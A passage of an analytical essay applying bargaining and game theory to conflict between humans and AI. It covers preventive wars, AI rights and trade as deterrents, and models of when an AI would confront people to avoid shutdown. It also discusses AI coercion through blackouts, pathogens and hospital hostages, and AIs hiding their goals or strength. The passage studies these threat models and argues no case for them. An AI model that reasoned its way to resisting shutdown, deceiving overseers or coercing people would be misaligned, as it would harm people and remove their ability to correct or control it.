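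Powell doubts that disagreement can explain the longest or the largest wars. After a few years of fighting, rebels and governments usually know each other's strength quite well, but many carry on. Britain and France spent the 1930s unsure of what Hitler wanted and made him larger and larger concessions. As Britain grew surer of what he wanted, it became more willing to fight. If uncertainty had been the whole problem, learning more should have helped Britain and France find terms that he would accept. For wars like these, Powell turns to the problem of trust.

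### When one side expects to grow stronger

Suppose that humans and an AI have one unit of resources to divide now and another unit later, and that war would again destroy a fifth. Humans would have a 0.8 chance of winning a war now, but by the second period the AI will have grown so much that humans' chance will be only 0.2. Both sides know these numbers.

If humans attack now, the winner takes the 1.6 units that war leaves of the original two. Humans have a 0.8 chance of winning, so they expect 0.8 × 1.6, or 1.28. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most the whole first unit now. In the second period, war would bring them only 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, because their chance of winning would have fallen to 0.2, so the AI need not offer more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.16 to them, which is less than they expect from war, so they attack.

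If the humans' chance of winning now were 0.7 instead of 0.8, war would be worth 1.12 to them and a deal would be possible. They attack in this example because they are strong now. With the same future prospects but a current chance below 0.725, they would settle.

The AI can expect only 0.32 from the war, so it would gladly promise humans the first unit and 0.3 of the second. If it kept the promise, humans would get 1.3 and the AI 0.7, and both would be better off than if they fought. But once the second period comes, the AI can cut humans' share of that unit from 0.3 to 0.16, and they will have to accept it. Humans know this in advance, so they have no reason to believe the promise, even if the AI has no wish to hurt anyone. The declining side need not expect an attack to choose war, because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept".

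Whether humans attack depends on who sets the terms later. The example follows Fearon in giving that power to the rising side. In Powell's version the declining side makes the offers, so humans could keep everything above the 0.64 that the AI would expect from a war in the second period. That leaves them 0.36, which raises the value of peace to 1.36, and they don't attack. But they may still attack if the AI will be strong for longer. With three periods instead of two, and the AI strong in the last two, war is worth 1.92 to humans and peace at most 1.72, even if they set all the terms.

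Powell finds that when both sides are patient and have a long future, the declining side is certain to do better by fighting if the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by (1−d), is larger than d. If d is 0.2, the shift must be more than 0.25. Smaller shifts can also lead to war if the rising side sets the terms. The following table gives both limits for wars of different destructiveness.

| Share destroyed by war (d) | Most that the two sides' estimates can add up to before no deal exists | Shift in the chance of winning beyond which patient sides fight, even if the declining side sets the terms |
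|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The two limits match because the problems have the same form. A lasting deal has to satisfy humans at their present strength and the AI at its future strength. In the example both strengths are 0.8, so they add up to 1.6, as they would if both sides were very overconfident, though neither is. The table also suggests that people who expect a war with AI to destroy half of everything have little reason to start one to prevent a shift in power, while those who expect little destruction are the most likely to attack.

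### How quickly AI might gain power

Rapid shifts of power are unusual between states. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare, which limits how many wars such shifts can explain. Goldstein argues that AI could be different. AI systems improve fairly predictably as companies train them with more data and computing power, but they also sometimes gain a new ability suddenly. They increasingly help to build their successors, so each improvement could speed up the next.

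Sudden gains worry him most, because a later result of Fearon's suggests that rational sides can often bargain their way through a gradual shift. The weaker side makes many small adjustments, none of them worth a war. A fast shift also leaves the declining power less time to find allies or build up its own strength. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on how far power shifts between chances to renegotiate. Governments that need two years to agree on a response to AI face a much larger shift each time than governments that need two months.

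The best current evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

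Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI roughly doubling the earlier pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that the company has already crossed it. In its amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic also puts itself over the threshold, but based on what it expects from future models. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

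These numbers are better evidence for Goldstein's third reason, that AI can speed up AI development, than for a forecast of war. METR measured progress on tasks, and nobody knows how much a higher score adds to w. For now, the gains also go to the people who use the models and may strengthen human defenses. They would count as AI power only if the systems stopped obeying. METR's main evidence is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic removed most of the findings METR considered most informative before publication, to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a sensible commercial reason, but it leaves governments guessing about the speed of the shift, as Fearon would expect among rivals who guard their secrets.

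Goldstein wants people to invest in better measurement, which would reduce disagreement about who would win but could also make a preventive attack more tempting. The humans in the two-period example attack because they know exactly how fast they are losing ground. Measurement would help most alongside Goldstein's other proposal, a cap on how fast AI capabilities grow, because people could use it to check that the AI side was staying within the cap.

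### Preventive wars in history

Goldstein's oldest case is the Peloponnesian War. The Greek historian Thucydides thought the growing power of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, had made the war inevitable. Some scholars explain the First World War in a similar way. Russia was rebuilding its army and railways and expected to finish by 1917, and German leaders thought their position would worsen if they waited.

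Fearon finds the German case less clear. Even if a stronger Russia had never attacked, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austria would have had to accept it. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody would have believed it, much as nobody believes the AI in the two-period example. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, which is odd if they wanted a war before Russia grew too strong. Fearon thinks fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war alone. Baliga and Sjöström mention a quite different reading by the historian Fritz Fischer, who argued that Germany wanted territory and markets. More than a century later, with the archives open, historians still disagree about how much of the decision came from fear. People judging an AI's motives during a crisis would have far less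 evidence.

In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. This is the closest of Goldstein's cases to an attack on an AI company or a data center, because Iraq's future power depended on one building. The attack was a single air raid and didn't grow into a long war. A preventive attack may stay small if the attacker can destroy the source of the shift in power all at once. An AI with copies in many data centers would not offer a single target like this.

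All three cases come from a list of wars and attacks. To learn how often a rising power provokes one, historians would also have to count the rising powers that nobody attacked. Fearon cites the political scientist Jack Levy's judgment that the fear of decline is rarely enough by itself to cause a war. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further and argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two pairs of states can have the same secrets and the same problems of trust, yet only one pair may fight. Explaining a particular war is then a little like explaining why a coin came up heads. At best, a forecast for humans and AI could show that the risk is high, but not which crisis would turn into a war.

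Declining states also have choices other than war and a full settlement. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War? (2021)* adds trade barriers to the usual model of preventive war. A declining state may keep barriers that cost both sides money, because an attack is less tempting when there is less to gain from it. It can also harass its rival to slow the rival's growth. People worried about AI could similarly keep it out of parts of the economy, or limit its access to chips, and accept slower growth. Neither side would be fighting, but both would be poorer than under a deal they could trust.

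That kind of peace can become expensive too. Powell points out that many models leave out the cost of staying armed. A state may attack because guarding against its rival forever would cost more than trying to get rid of it once. Governments that had to inspect every large data center every year, and keep manual backups for everything AI runs, might eventually decide the same about AI.

### Bargains that change the balance of power

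The bargain itself may also shift power, because humans and an AI may need to bargain over the things that make them powerful. Goldstein's two examples are an off-switch and the right of AI systems to improve themselves.

If d is 0.2, a war is worth 0.56 to an AI with a 0.7 chance of winning it. Suppose humans offer the AI a generous share of resources in return for accepting an off-switch, which would cut its chance of winning to 0.3. Once it accepts, a war is worth only 0.24 to it, so humans can reduce its share to that. An AI that foresaw this would refuse, even if the humans were sincere. The roles reverse in a bargain over self-improvement. An AI might promise to use its new abilities only for medicine, but once it had them, people could not enforce the promise.

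Finland faced a similar offer in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The islands mattered much less to Finland than peace did, but Finnish leaders refused because they believed he would use the stronger position to demand more. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to credibly promise not to may have helped cause a war both sides wanted to avoid. Baliga and Sjöström call the general problem "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders and made them a bigger threat.

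Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because limited self-improvement still means a limited shift of power. That seems too pessimistic, since rational sides are most likely to get through a shift without fighting when it is limited. An off-switch could cover a few data centers at first and more later. In the example above, a single cut of 0.4 in the AI's chance would exceed the limit of 0.25, but four cuts of 0.1 would each stay under it. Baliga and Sjöström report a similar result for governments facing rebels. If power grows smoothly with wealth and the rebels can keep short-term promises, a series of small deals may be better than a war.

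The same method could work against people. They might grant AI systems a little more freedom each year, never enough to be worth fighting over, and end up with no power to refuse anything. This would be peaceful in the bargaining model's sense, since both sides would avoid the waste of war, but the model doesn't show that the peace would be good for the side losing ground. The outcome would look much like the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

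Small steps also require each side to see how strong the other has become. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry (2026)* identifies an obstacle to agreement here: people may not know how capable the AI has become. It treats the commitment problem caused by the AI's growing power as a separate problem.

The rising side can also give up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, so the rivals had less reason to attack. An AI could hand over computing power or let people run its data centers. People would need to verify that it had no hidden copies, and it would need to trust them not to exploit its weakness. If researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its inner workings, they might be able to check directly whether it intends to keep its promises, which no state can do with another.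 They can't do this reliably yet, and the AI would still have no comparable way to check what people intend.

### How well the model fits humans and AI

Baliga and Sjöström list the usual simplifications in models of war: two unified parties compete for something they can divide however they like, they make no mistakes, they don't pay to keep weapons in peacetime, and a war ends the game for good. Researchers have relaxed all of these assumptions for human wars, and some matter more for AI.

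The assumption that war settles everything is especially doubtful. Humans attack in the two-period example because victory gives them the second unit as well as the first. But people who defeated an AI would still know how to build another. Suppose a rival company does so, and by the second period humans are back to a settlement of 0.16. Winning the war would then give them 0.8 in the first period and 0.16 in the second. With a 0.8 chance of winning, attacking is worth about 0.77, far less than the 1.16 they could get from peace. A preventive war makes sense only if people can also stop one another from rebuilding what they destroyed. Governments that could agree to prevent rebuilding might have been able to agree to slow AI down in the first place.

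Humans are not a single party either. Goldstein thinks this matters less than the structure of the game, but Powell describes a case in which countries fight only because factions inside them can't commit to sharing power with one another. Similarly, a company or government that expected to lose its position to the people who controlled AI might attack the AI systems to protect itself from those people, even if humanity as a whole would do better to settle.

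The model also needs two sides of roughly comparable power. In theory, a deal exists even when the AI is almost certain to win, but avoiding war may save the AI too little to give it much reason to bargain. If w is 0.99 and war destroys only 1% of the resources, the AI will accept anything above about 98% of the total, and a deal would leave humans with between about 1% and 2%. One reader of Goldstein's work disputed his assumption that roughly human-level power covers a wide range. If AI systems pass through that range in months, most of his analysis applies only briefly. The reader still found it useful to show that the usual limits on war could fail even if AI had no overwhelming advantage.

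Another reader rejected the whole approach because, in their view, an AI catastrophe would be more like a hurricane or an asteroid than a dispute with a rival, and nobody can negotiate with a natural disaster. On this view, working out how ants might negotiate with people would solve only a small part of the ants' problem.

The objection is strong against an AI that has already won, or one that pursues its goal regardless of what people offer. It is weaker before an AI has won, because an AI that plans ahead, unlike a hurricane, might hide its strength or change course when threatened. People also have to build the AI, and while it is still weak, they have to decide whether to stop it, bargain with it or let it grow. If they believe it will soon be as unstoppable as a hurricane, they are in the position of the humans in the two-period example, except that they expect their power to decline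 even more steeply. A short period of comparable power would leave little time for bargaining and give people who could still win a stronger reason to attack.

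## When striking first looks rational, and whether trade could change that

Humans and an AI might attack each other even if neither was gaining power. Salib and Goldstein think this is the likely result under present law, because each side would do better to attack whatever the other did. Their game leaves out bargaining. Each side either attacks or ignores the other, with these payoffs (humans' first):

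| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If the AI ignores humans, they get 3,000 by ignoring it and 5,000 by attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 0 by ignoring it and 1,000 by attacking. The AI's payoffs are the same, so attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides. Each gets 1,000, when each could have had 3,000 if both had ignored the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the first game that Bill and Rose played with their caps.

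In this game, attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, that includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have new goals, since it would then stop pursuing its old ones. Anything less is risky because the other side could recover and strike back.

The order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein get that order by assuming that a winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that two attacks destroy more than one, and that attacking is much better than being caught defending. The result depends most on the last assumption, because a surprise attack would be worth far less if a side that had waited could still hit back hard.

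Mutual attack shrinks the total from 6,000 to 2,000, so d is about 0.67. In the bargaining model, a war this destructive would leave a very wide range of possible settlements. But here each side could get 5,000 from a surprise attack, and no division of 6,000 gives both sides that much. Peace would have to be worth more than 10,000 in total for neither side to be tempted to strike first.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people might attack even an AI that does useful work, because the law treats AI systems as property. A system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80%, so the company that owns it will want to switch it off or retrain it. The company gets the benefit of the change, while the AI's retaliation could fall on anyone who might take the company's side. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Threatening to punish it would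 do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

### Why a right not to be harmed would do little

One remedy would be to forbid people from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent, but its owner could still make it work all the time. Humans would then choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI would choose between obeying and attacking.

Salib and Goldstein suppose that this protection gives an exploited but obedient AI a payoff of 1,500 instead of 0, and leaves humans with 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting the humans who exploit it, which would bring it only 1,000. Humans also do better by exploiting the AI than by ignoring it, which would bring them 3,000. The result is peace, but it depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI. If they ignored it instead, it could raise its payoff from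 3,000 to 5,000 by attacking them.

A small change in the numbers also ends this peace. The AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000, and humans will keep exploiting it only if they get more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no level of protection can satisfy both.

The AI might also not believe the promise. Everything this protection gives the AI comes at humans' expense, so they would be tempted to weaken it later. If the AI was also growing stronger, humans would have the usual motive for preventive war. An AI that expects humans to break their promise faces the same incentives as if they had never made it.

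### Replacing one battle with many trades

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Trade can leave both sides better off, unlike a right that only protects the AI systems.

Without a court, a sale is a prisoner's dilemma like the cap swap. Suppose a buyer and a seller each have 1 if they don't trade and 3 if they do, but either could get 5 by cheating the other, so no trade happens. If a court penalizes cheating so that it brings only 2, both keep the bargain.

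A contract not to go to war wouldn't work, because the winner would leave nobody able to sue and perhaps no court to hear the case. But an AI could agree to design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked, and an ordinary court could enforce the deal if either side cheated. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue, because an offer from someone free to destroy it would be closer to a threat. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of the merchants it imprisoned. Lenders could not recover their money, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones.

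Trade can continue for as long as both sides survive, while a decisive attack happens only once. At 3 per round, each side earns more than 5,000 over 1,667 rounds, which is more than it could get from a surprise attack, so both have a reason to keep trading.

The figure treats a payment in round 1,667 as equal to a payment today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more rounds are needed, but enough discounting can defeat their argument. If the discount factor per round, β, is 0.99, a payment of 3 per round forever is worth only 300 today, and it is worth more than 5,000 only if β is above 0.9994. The result therefore depends heavily on how often the two sides trade. For an AI that discounts the future by 5% a year, trades worth 3 each add up to about 21,000 if they happen daily but only 60 if they happen yearly.

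Doubt that the arrangement will last has the same effect. Even a perfectly patient AI expects only 3,000 from trade if there is a 0.1% chance in each round that people repeal its rights and end it. The chance would have to be below 0.06% per round for trade to beat a surprise attack.

A known end date would be even worse. In the last round, each side would compare 3 with 5,000 and attack. Expecting that, both would attack a round earlier, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result needs a game with no fixed end. AI companies regularly retire old models, sometimes on dates announced in advance. For the result to hold, they would have to stop retiring any AI that might fight back, unless it was content to leave its affairs to a successor.

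### When peace depends on trust

Salib and Goldstein point out that war is still possible even if trade becomes worth more than a surprise attack, because an AI that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Humans and the AI are then in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers peace if it expects peace and war if it expects war. Bill and Rose were in the same position once a court could fine them.

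In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by attacking even if it is certain that the other won't, so reassurance is useless. In an assurance game, a side has reason to attack only if it fears that the other will, so reassurance can prevent a war.

The more valuable trade is, the less trust the two sides need. If the trading future is worth 5,100 to each, a side should trade only if it thinks the chance of the other attacking is below 9%. At 6,000 the limit is 50%, and at 10,000 it is 83%. Salib and Goldstein expect cooperation to be the natural choice because it is worth far more than war, but it also has to be worth clearly more than a surprise attack. On their figures, 1,667 rounds of trade would barely make peace possible, and making it safe would take many more.

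They therefore want governments to grant these rights early, before any AI is dangerous. People could take everything a weak AI produces, so by letting it keep a share they give something up and show that they mean to cooperate. This gesture would be more convincing if the same people stayed in charge. An AI might reasonably wonder whether a government elected ten years later, facing a much stronger AI and an angry public, would feel bound to honor those rights.

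A draft essay posted online in 2025 changes Salib and Goldstein's payoffs to reflect how much the two sides depend on each other, which produces different games. With moderate dependence, peace is worth 3,500 to each, while a surprise attack is worth 3,000 to humans and 4,000 to the AI. Humans no longer gain by attacking a peaceful AI, but the AI still gains by attacking peaceful humans, so humans who know this will attack too. With deep dependence, peace is worth 4,000 to each and a surprise attack only 2,000 to humans and 3,000 to the AI. Each side then does best by keeping the peace if the other does, which makes it an assurance game. In another version, peace is an equilibrium while the AI relies on the laboratory that built it, but not once it learns to survive alone.

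All these payoffs are invented, as Salib and Goldstein's are, but they show that preventing war requires the AI to depend on people as well as people on the AI. Otherwise, the AI's temptation to strike first can be enough to start a war.

There is some evidence that trade makes peace more likely among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners, and none of this research covers a partner that could soon learn to do without the trade.

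### Which AI systems the proposal covers

Salib and Goldstein expect rights to matter only for AIs of intermediate power. People can control a weak AI whether or not it has rights, and an overwhelmingly strong one might have no reason to trade.

Salib and Goldstein would also withhold some rights from AI systems in the middle range. A right to improve themselves could shift power too quickly, and a right to copy themselves could soon leave people outnumbered by AIs that coordinate easily. A right to privacy would make it harder for people to judge how strong an AI was. They take no firm position on voting rights for AI.

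An AI could use its earnings to become overwhelmingly strong, so Salib and Goldstein would impose legal duties on it. The law would forbid an AI to improve itself without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence, and might require it to report how it used its computing power. A court would base the penalty on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if nobody had yet been harmed. The law can deter an AI that has property and a business because it has something to lose.

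Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs rights does not make war more likely, since war is practically certain without them. This follows only if the game without rights is a prisoner's dilemma, and they acknowledge that others might model it as an assurance game. In an assurance game, people and AI might keep the peace without such rights, and making the AI rich could then do more harm than good.

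### What a shutdown would cost the AI

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when an AI would choose to take over. It does not assume the AI's payoffs. The AI's choice depends on how patient it is, how likely people are to shut it down and what it would lose in a takeover.

The AI earns a reward of 1 in every period in which it runs. If it cooperates, there is a chance s in each period that people shut it down for good, after which it earns nothing. Each period is therefore worth β(1−s) times the one before, and the whole future is worth

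1/(1−β(1−s))

If the AI confronts people instead, it gives up the current period's reward and pays a cost C. It then earns 1 in every later period with no risk of shutdown, so confrontation is worth

−C + β/(1−β)

With β at 0.99 and s at 0.01, cooperating is worth 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − C. The AI does better by confronting people if C is below 48.75, so it would give up almost 49 periods of reward to remove a 1% risk per period. A less patient AI would give up much less. With β at 0.9 and s at 0.1, the limit on C is about 3.7. With both at 0.5, the AI would not confront people even if C were zero.

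Saklakov represents an aligned AI as one with C so high that confrontation is never worthwhile. This is closer to a definition of alignment than a finding about it, and he warns that checking whether a real system meets the condition could be impossible with any practical amount of computation.

He also assumes that the AI wants to go on collecting rewards itself. He defends this with a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that for most possible goals, in many simple environments, the best plan avoids shutdown. But developers don't pick goals at random. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack spent the end of their runs writing scripts that could only help others, which an agent that valued only its own future would not do.

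The AI in Saklakov's model attacks only because it fears being shut down. If the risk of shutdown, s, is zero, cooperating is worth 100 and confronting at most 99, so the AI stays peaceful even when a takeover carries no penalty. Salib and Goldstein's AI also wants what people own, and would attack them even if they never meant to shut it down. People could keep Saklakov's AI peaceful by convincing it that it was safe, but they would have to give Salib and Goldstein's AI more to gain from peace.

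### Whether people should strike first

Saklakov then gives people a choice too. They either trust the AI or preempt it by shutting it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If people trust the AI and it cooperates, both do well. This is the best outcome for people, but the AI may do even better by fighting people who trust it, which would be a catastrophe for them. People lose the AI's services if they shut down a cooperative one, and both sides do badly if people preempt and the AI fights.

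Saklakov concludes that peace is stable only if the AI would lose by fighting people who trust it. If it would gain, people foresee the attack and preempt it. He calls preempting their dominant strategy, but under his own payoffs people do better to trust an AI that cooperates. Only the AI would gain by attacking a side that cooperates, so the game is not a full prisoner's dilemma. If the AI would lose by fighting people who trust it, but would still rather fight than let people shut it down, the game becomes an assurance game.

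A more serious problem with Saklakov's conclusion is that he keeps s fixed even when people decide to trust the AI, so a trusted AI still faces the same risk of shutdown. If trust meant that s was zero, the AI would never gain by fighting, and peace would always be an equilibrium. s would not have to be exactly zero, because with β at 0.99 and C at 1, the AI stays peaceful as long as s is below about 0.02% per period. That is still a demanding condition, because the AI would have to believe it holds under every future owner and government.

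### If a takeover might fail

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. The following extension of his model, which is not in his paper, gives it a chance q of succeeding and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. Confrontation is then worth −C + qβ/(1−β). With β at 0.99 and C at 1, the AI attacks if q is above these limits:

| Chance of shutdown per period (s) | Value of cooperating | Chance of success (q) above which the AI attacks |
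|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | It never attacks |
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.10 |

A greater threat of shutdown makes an attack more attractive because the AI has less to lose. When s is 0.01, the AI needs slightly better than even odds of success to attack, but when s is 0.1, it needs only about one chance in ten. Better defenses make an attack less attractive by lowering q. If people raised s from 0.01 to 0.1, they would have to bring q down to about 0.10 to be sure that the AI stayed peaceful. Raising the cost of an attack helps less. If C were 10 instead of 1, the chance of success the AI needs would rise by only about 0.09 for each positive s, and the AI would no longer attack at all when s was 0.001.

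In this model, s is the risk of shutdown for an AI that behaves well. Threatening to shut down only AIs that attack would therefore not make good behavior less rewarding. The dangerous policy is to shut AIs down often and unpredictably, whatever they do, while leaving them a fair chance of escape.

But conditions that make an attack more attractive can also make a successful takeover less likely. Suppose an AI has a 0.4 chance of success now and will have a 0.9 chance after ten periods. If s is 0.01, its best plan is to behave well and wait, which is worth about 81 to it, compared with 39 for attacking now. It will probably survive the wait, and the overall chance of a takeover is about 81%. If s is 0.1, waiting is worth only 34, so the AI attacks at once, and the chance of a takeover falls to 40%.

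If the AI's chance of success were going to stay at 0.4, the same pressure would be a mistake, because raising s from 0.01 to 0.1 would cause an attack by an AI that would otherwise have remained peaceful. The right policy therefore depends on whether the AI is getting stronger relative to human defenses, and people might not be able to tell.

### Freedom and the off-switch

Matthew Barnett's essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues for reducing the AI's fear. He expects the first AI systems with their own long-term goals to be too weak to take over the world. People could switch them off or alter them at any moment, so they would have good reason to hide their goals or escape. Efforts to control them would make them better at deception, which would lead people to control them more tightly.

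Barnett's example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it has roughly human abilities and the law lets it own property, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly. Theft or violence could get it shut down, and then it would get no paperclips. He wants to combine legal freedoms with some controls. He also thinks people would lose little by granting these freedoms if alignment turned out to be easy, because an AI that shared their goals could give them its earnings.

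A commenter compares this to stopping burglary by handing burglars the money, and argues that whatever the laws are, some AI will gain by breaking them. An AI with property can make more paperclips than one without, but it might make even more if it could also start a pandemic, which couldn't infect it. Barnett replies that people with competing goals don't usually go to war. He thinks well-chosen laws would give the great majority of AIs a reason to cooperate, though not, for example, an AI that values stealing for its own sake.

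The commenter's first good answer is that people rarely look hard for ways to cheat, partly because most of them want to fit in, and an AI may not share that wish. The second is that a single AI could release a pathogen even if most AIs cooperated. Fearon's point that rational sides can find a settlement is also less reassuring here, because a bargain with an AI that could secretly start a pandemic would amount to extortion. Once people had given in, the same AI or another could demand more. Barnett's case works better for reducing the number of AIs with a motive to attack than for handling those that still have one.

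*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) proposes that people loosen their control of AI gradually, as parents do with children. It cites the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who argues that trying to keep an advanced AI under control could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. He thinks even a short period in which humans and the AI could hurt each other might push them into war.

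Mossakowski and Grass also look for a peaceful outcome using a different concept from game theory, the Berge equilibrium, in which each player makes the choice that is best for the other. Mutual peace is a Berge equilibrium in Salib and Goldstein's game, because the AI gets 3,000 if humans ignore it and 0 if they attack. But players who choose this way already care about each other, and the original problem was that a misaligned AI might not care about people at all. A good upbringing might instil that concern, though the AI would then no longer be misaligned in the way the game assumes.

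The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has warned that granting AI systems rights would prevent people from shutting them down. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights might be hard to withdraw once AI systems had become part of everyday life, but they expect people to unite and override those rights if an AI tried to seize power and failed. That is plausible, but people would most need to be able to shut the AI down before such an attempt, when the evidence was still in dispute and many businesses depended on the AI.

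Leibo and colleagues, whose work Mossakowski and Grass discuss, would split legal personhood into parts, so that an AI could make contracts without any protection from shutdown. This would answer Bengio's objection, but an AI that kept all its contracts would have as much to fear as before. A compromise would be to allow shutdown only when an AI had broken certain laws, which would keep s low for AIs that obeyed them. People would then have to be good at detecting violations, since an AI that hid them well would have the same protection as one that had committed none.

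## Threats, coercion and whether fighting would stay limited

A law under which people shut down only the AIs that break it works through a threat. Coercion means getting someone to comply by threatening harm if they refuse. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* contrasts it with brute force. An army uses brute force when it storms a city, and coercion when it gets the city to surrender by threatening to burn it. Threats can aim at deterrence, discouraging someone from acting, as the law does, or at compellence, making someone act. An AI that blacked out one city and threatened to black out another unless people gave it a data center would be trying to compel them.

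Coercion could give an AI influence long before it could win a war. Schelling points out that armies usually had to defeat the enemy's forces before they could do decisive harm to its people, and that nuclear weapons made this unnecessary. An AI that could cut off electricity or release a pathogen might also be able to do such harm without first defeating an army. In the bargaining model, if an AI has a 10% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, people would give up at most 28% of the total to avoid it. If war would destroy 80%, they would give up as much as 82%, even though the AI's chance of winning is the same.

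Threats can also achieve things that force can't. In Schelling's example, a fighter can knock a man out, but to make him walk to jail, the fighter needs a hold that hurts until he walks. An AI that still needed people to run power stations and chip factories would similarly have reason to frighten them rather than kill them. Taking hostages is the purest form of this coercion. Genghis Khan made captive women, children and old men march ahead of his army, so that anyone who resisted would kill them first. An AI could likewise use patients who depend on a hospital's computers as hostages.

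### When a target gives in

Suppose the target of a threat would lose 10 by complying and 100 if the threat were carried out. If the target sees a 5% chance that the threatener will follow through, its expected loss from refusing is 5, so it should refuse. At 20%, the expected loss is 20, and it should comply. The break-even point is 10%, the loss from complying divided by the loss from the threatened harm. An AI that demanded some computing power and threatened a long blackout might therefore get its way even if most officials thought it was bluffing. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, notes that threats are somewhat implausible by nature, because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off. The threatener only has to make the threat plausible enough for the target to comply.

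Schelling adds that the target must believe that complying will spare it. If it sees a 5% chance of a blackout even after it complies, its expected loss from complying rises to 15, and the break-even point rises to 15%. Expecting more demands also raises the break-even point. A target that expects to give in five times would lose 50, so it should refuse unless it thinks refusing carries at least a 50% chance of a blackout.

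This problem is worse when people make the threat. Suppose they tell an AI to hand back some servers it has taken or be shut down, and that giving up the servers is again a loss of 10 to the AI and being shut down a loss of 100. People who have just watched an AI take over servers may want to shut it down or retrain it even if it complies. If the AI expects a 95% chance of shutdown after refusing and a 90% chance after complying, its expected loss is 95 if it refuses and 100 if it complies, because complying also means giving up the servers. It therefore refuses, even though it is almost certain that people will carry out their threat. To coerce an AI, people would have to convince it that complying was much safer than refusing, which may be harder than convincing it that they would punish a refusal.

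For a threat to work, the AI must also care about the harm. Schelling remarks that drivers bully each other on the road, but that a threat of damage doesn't work on an unmanned vehicle. He also observes that the same bombs can frighten one person and merely inconvenience another. The air raids of 1940 might have made Londoners panic, but to Churchill they were mainly a cause of lost work. Shutting down a thousand copies of an AI might likewise somewhat reduce the AI side's capacity without changing the remaining copies' plans.

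*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that extortion is more likely when carrying out the threat would hurt the target much more than the threatener. An AI might lose little by sabotaging a power grid that its own servers didn't use, while people who shut down an AI that ran their hospitals and banks would also hurt themselves.

### Making a threat believable

Once a target has refused, carrying out the threat usually gains the threatener nothing. A target that knows this has no reason to give in. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda mainly about conflict between advanced AI systems, describes three ways a threat can still be credible. A threatener that expects many encounters can build a reputation for following through. People also often punish unfair treatment even when this leaves them worse off. In experiments, they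 reject another player's offer of a small share of a sum of money, even though both players then get nothing. Finally, a threatener can bind itself in advance, so that it has to carry out the threat if the target refuses.

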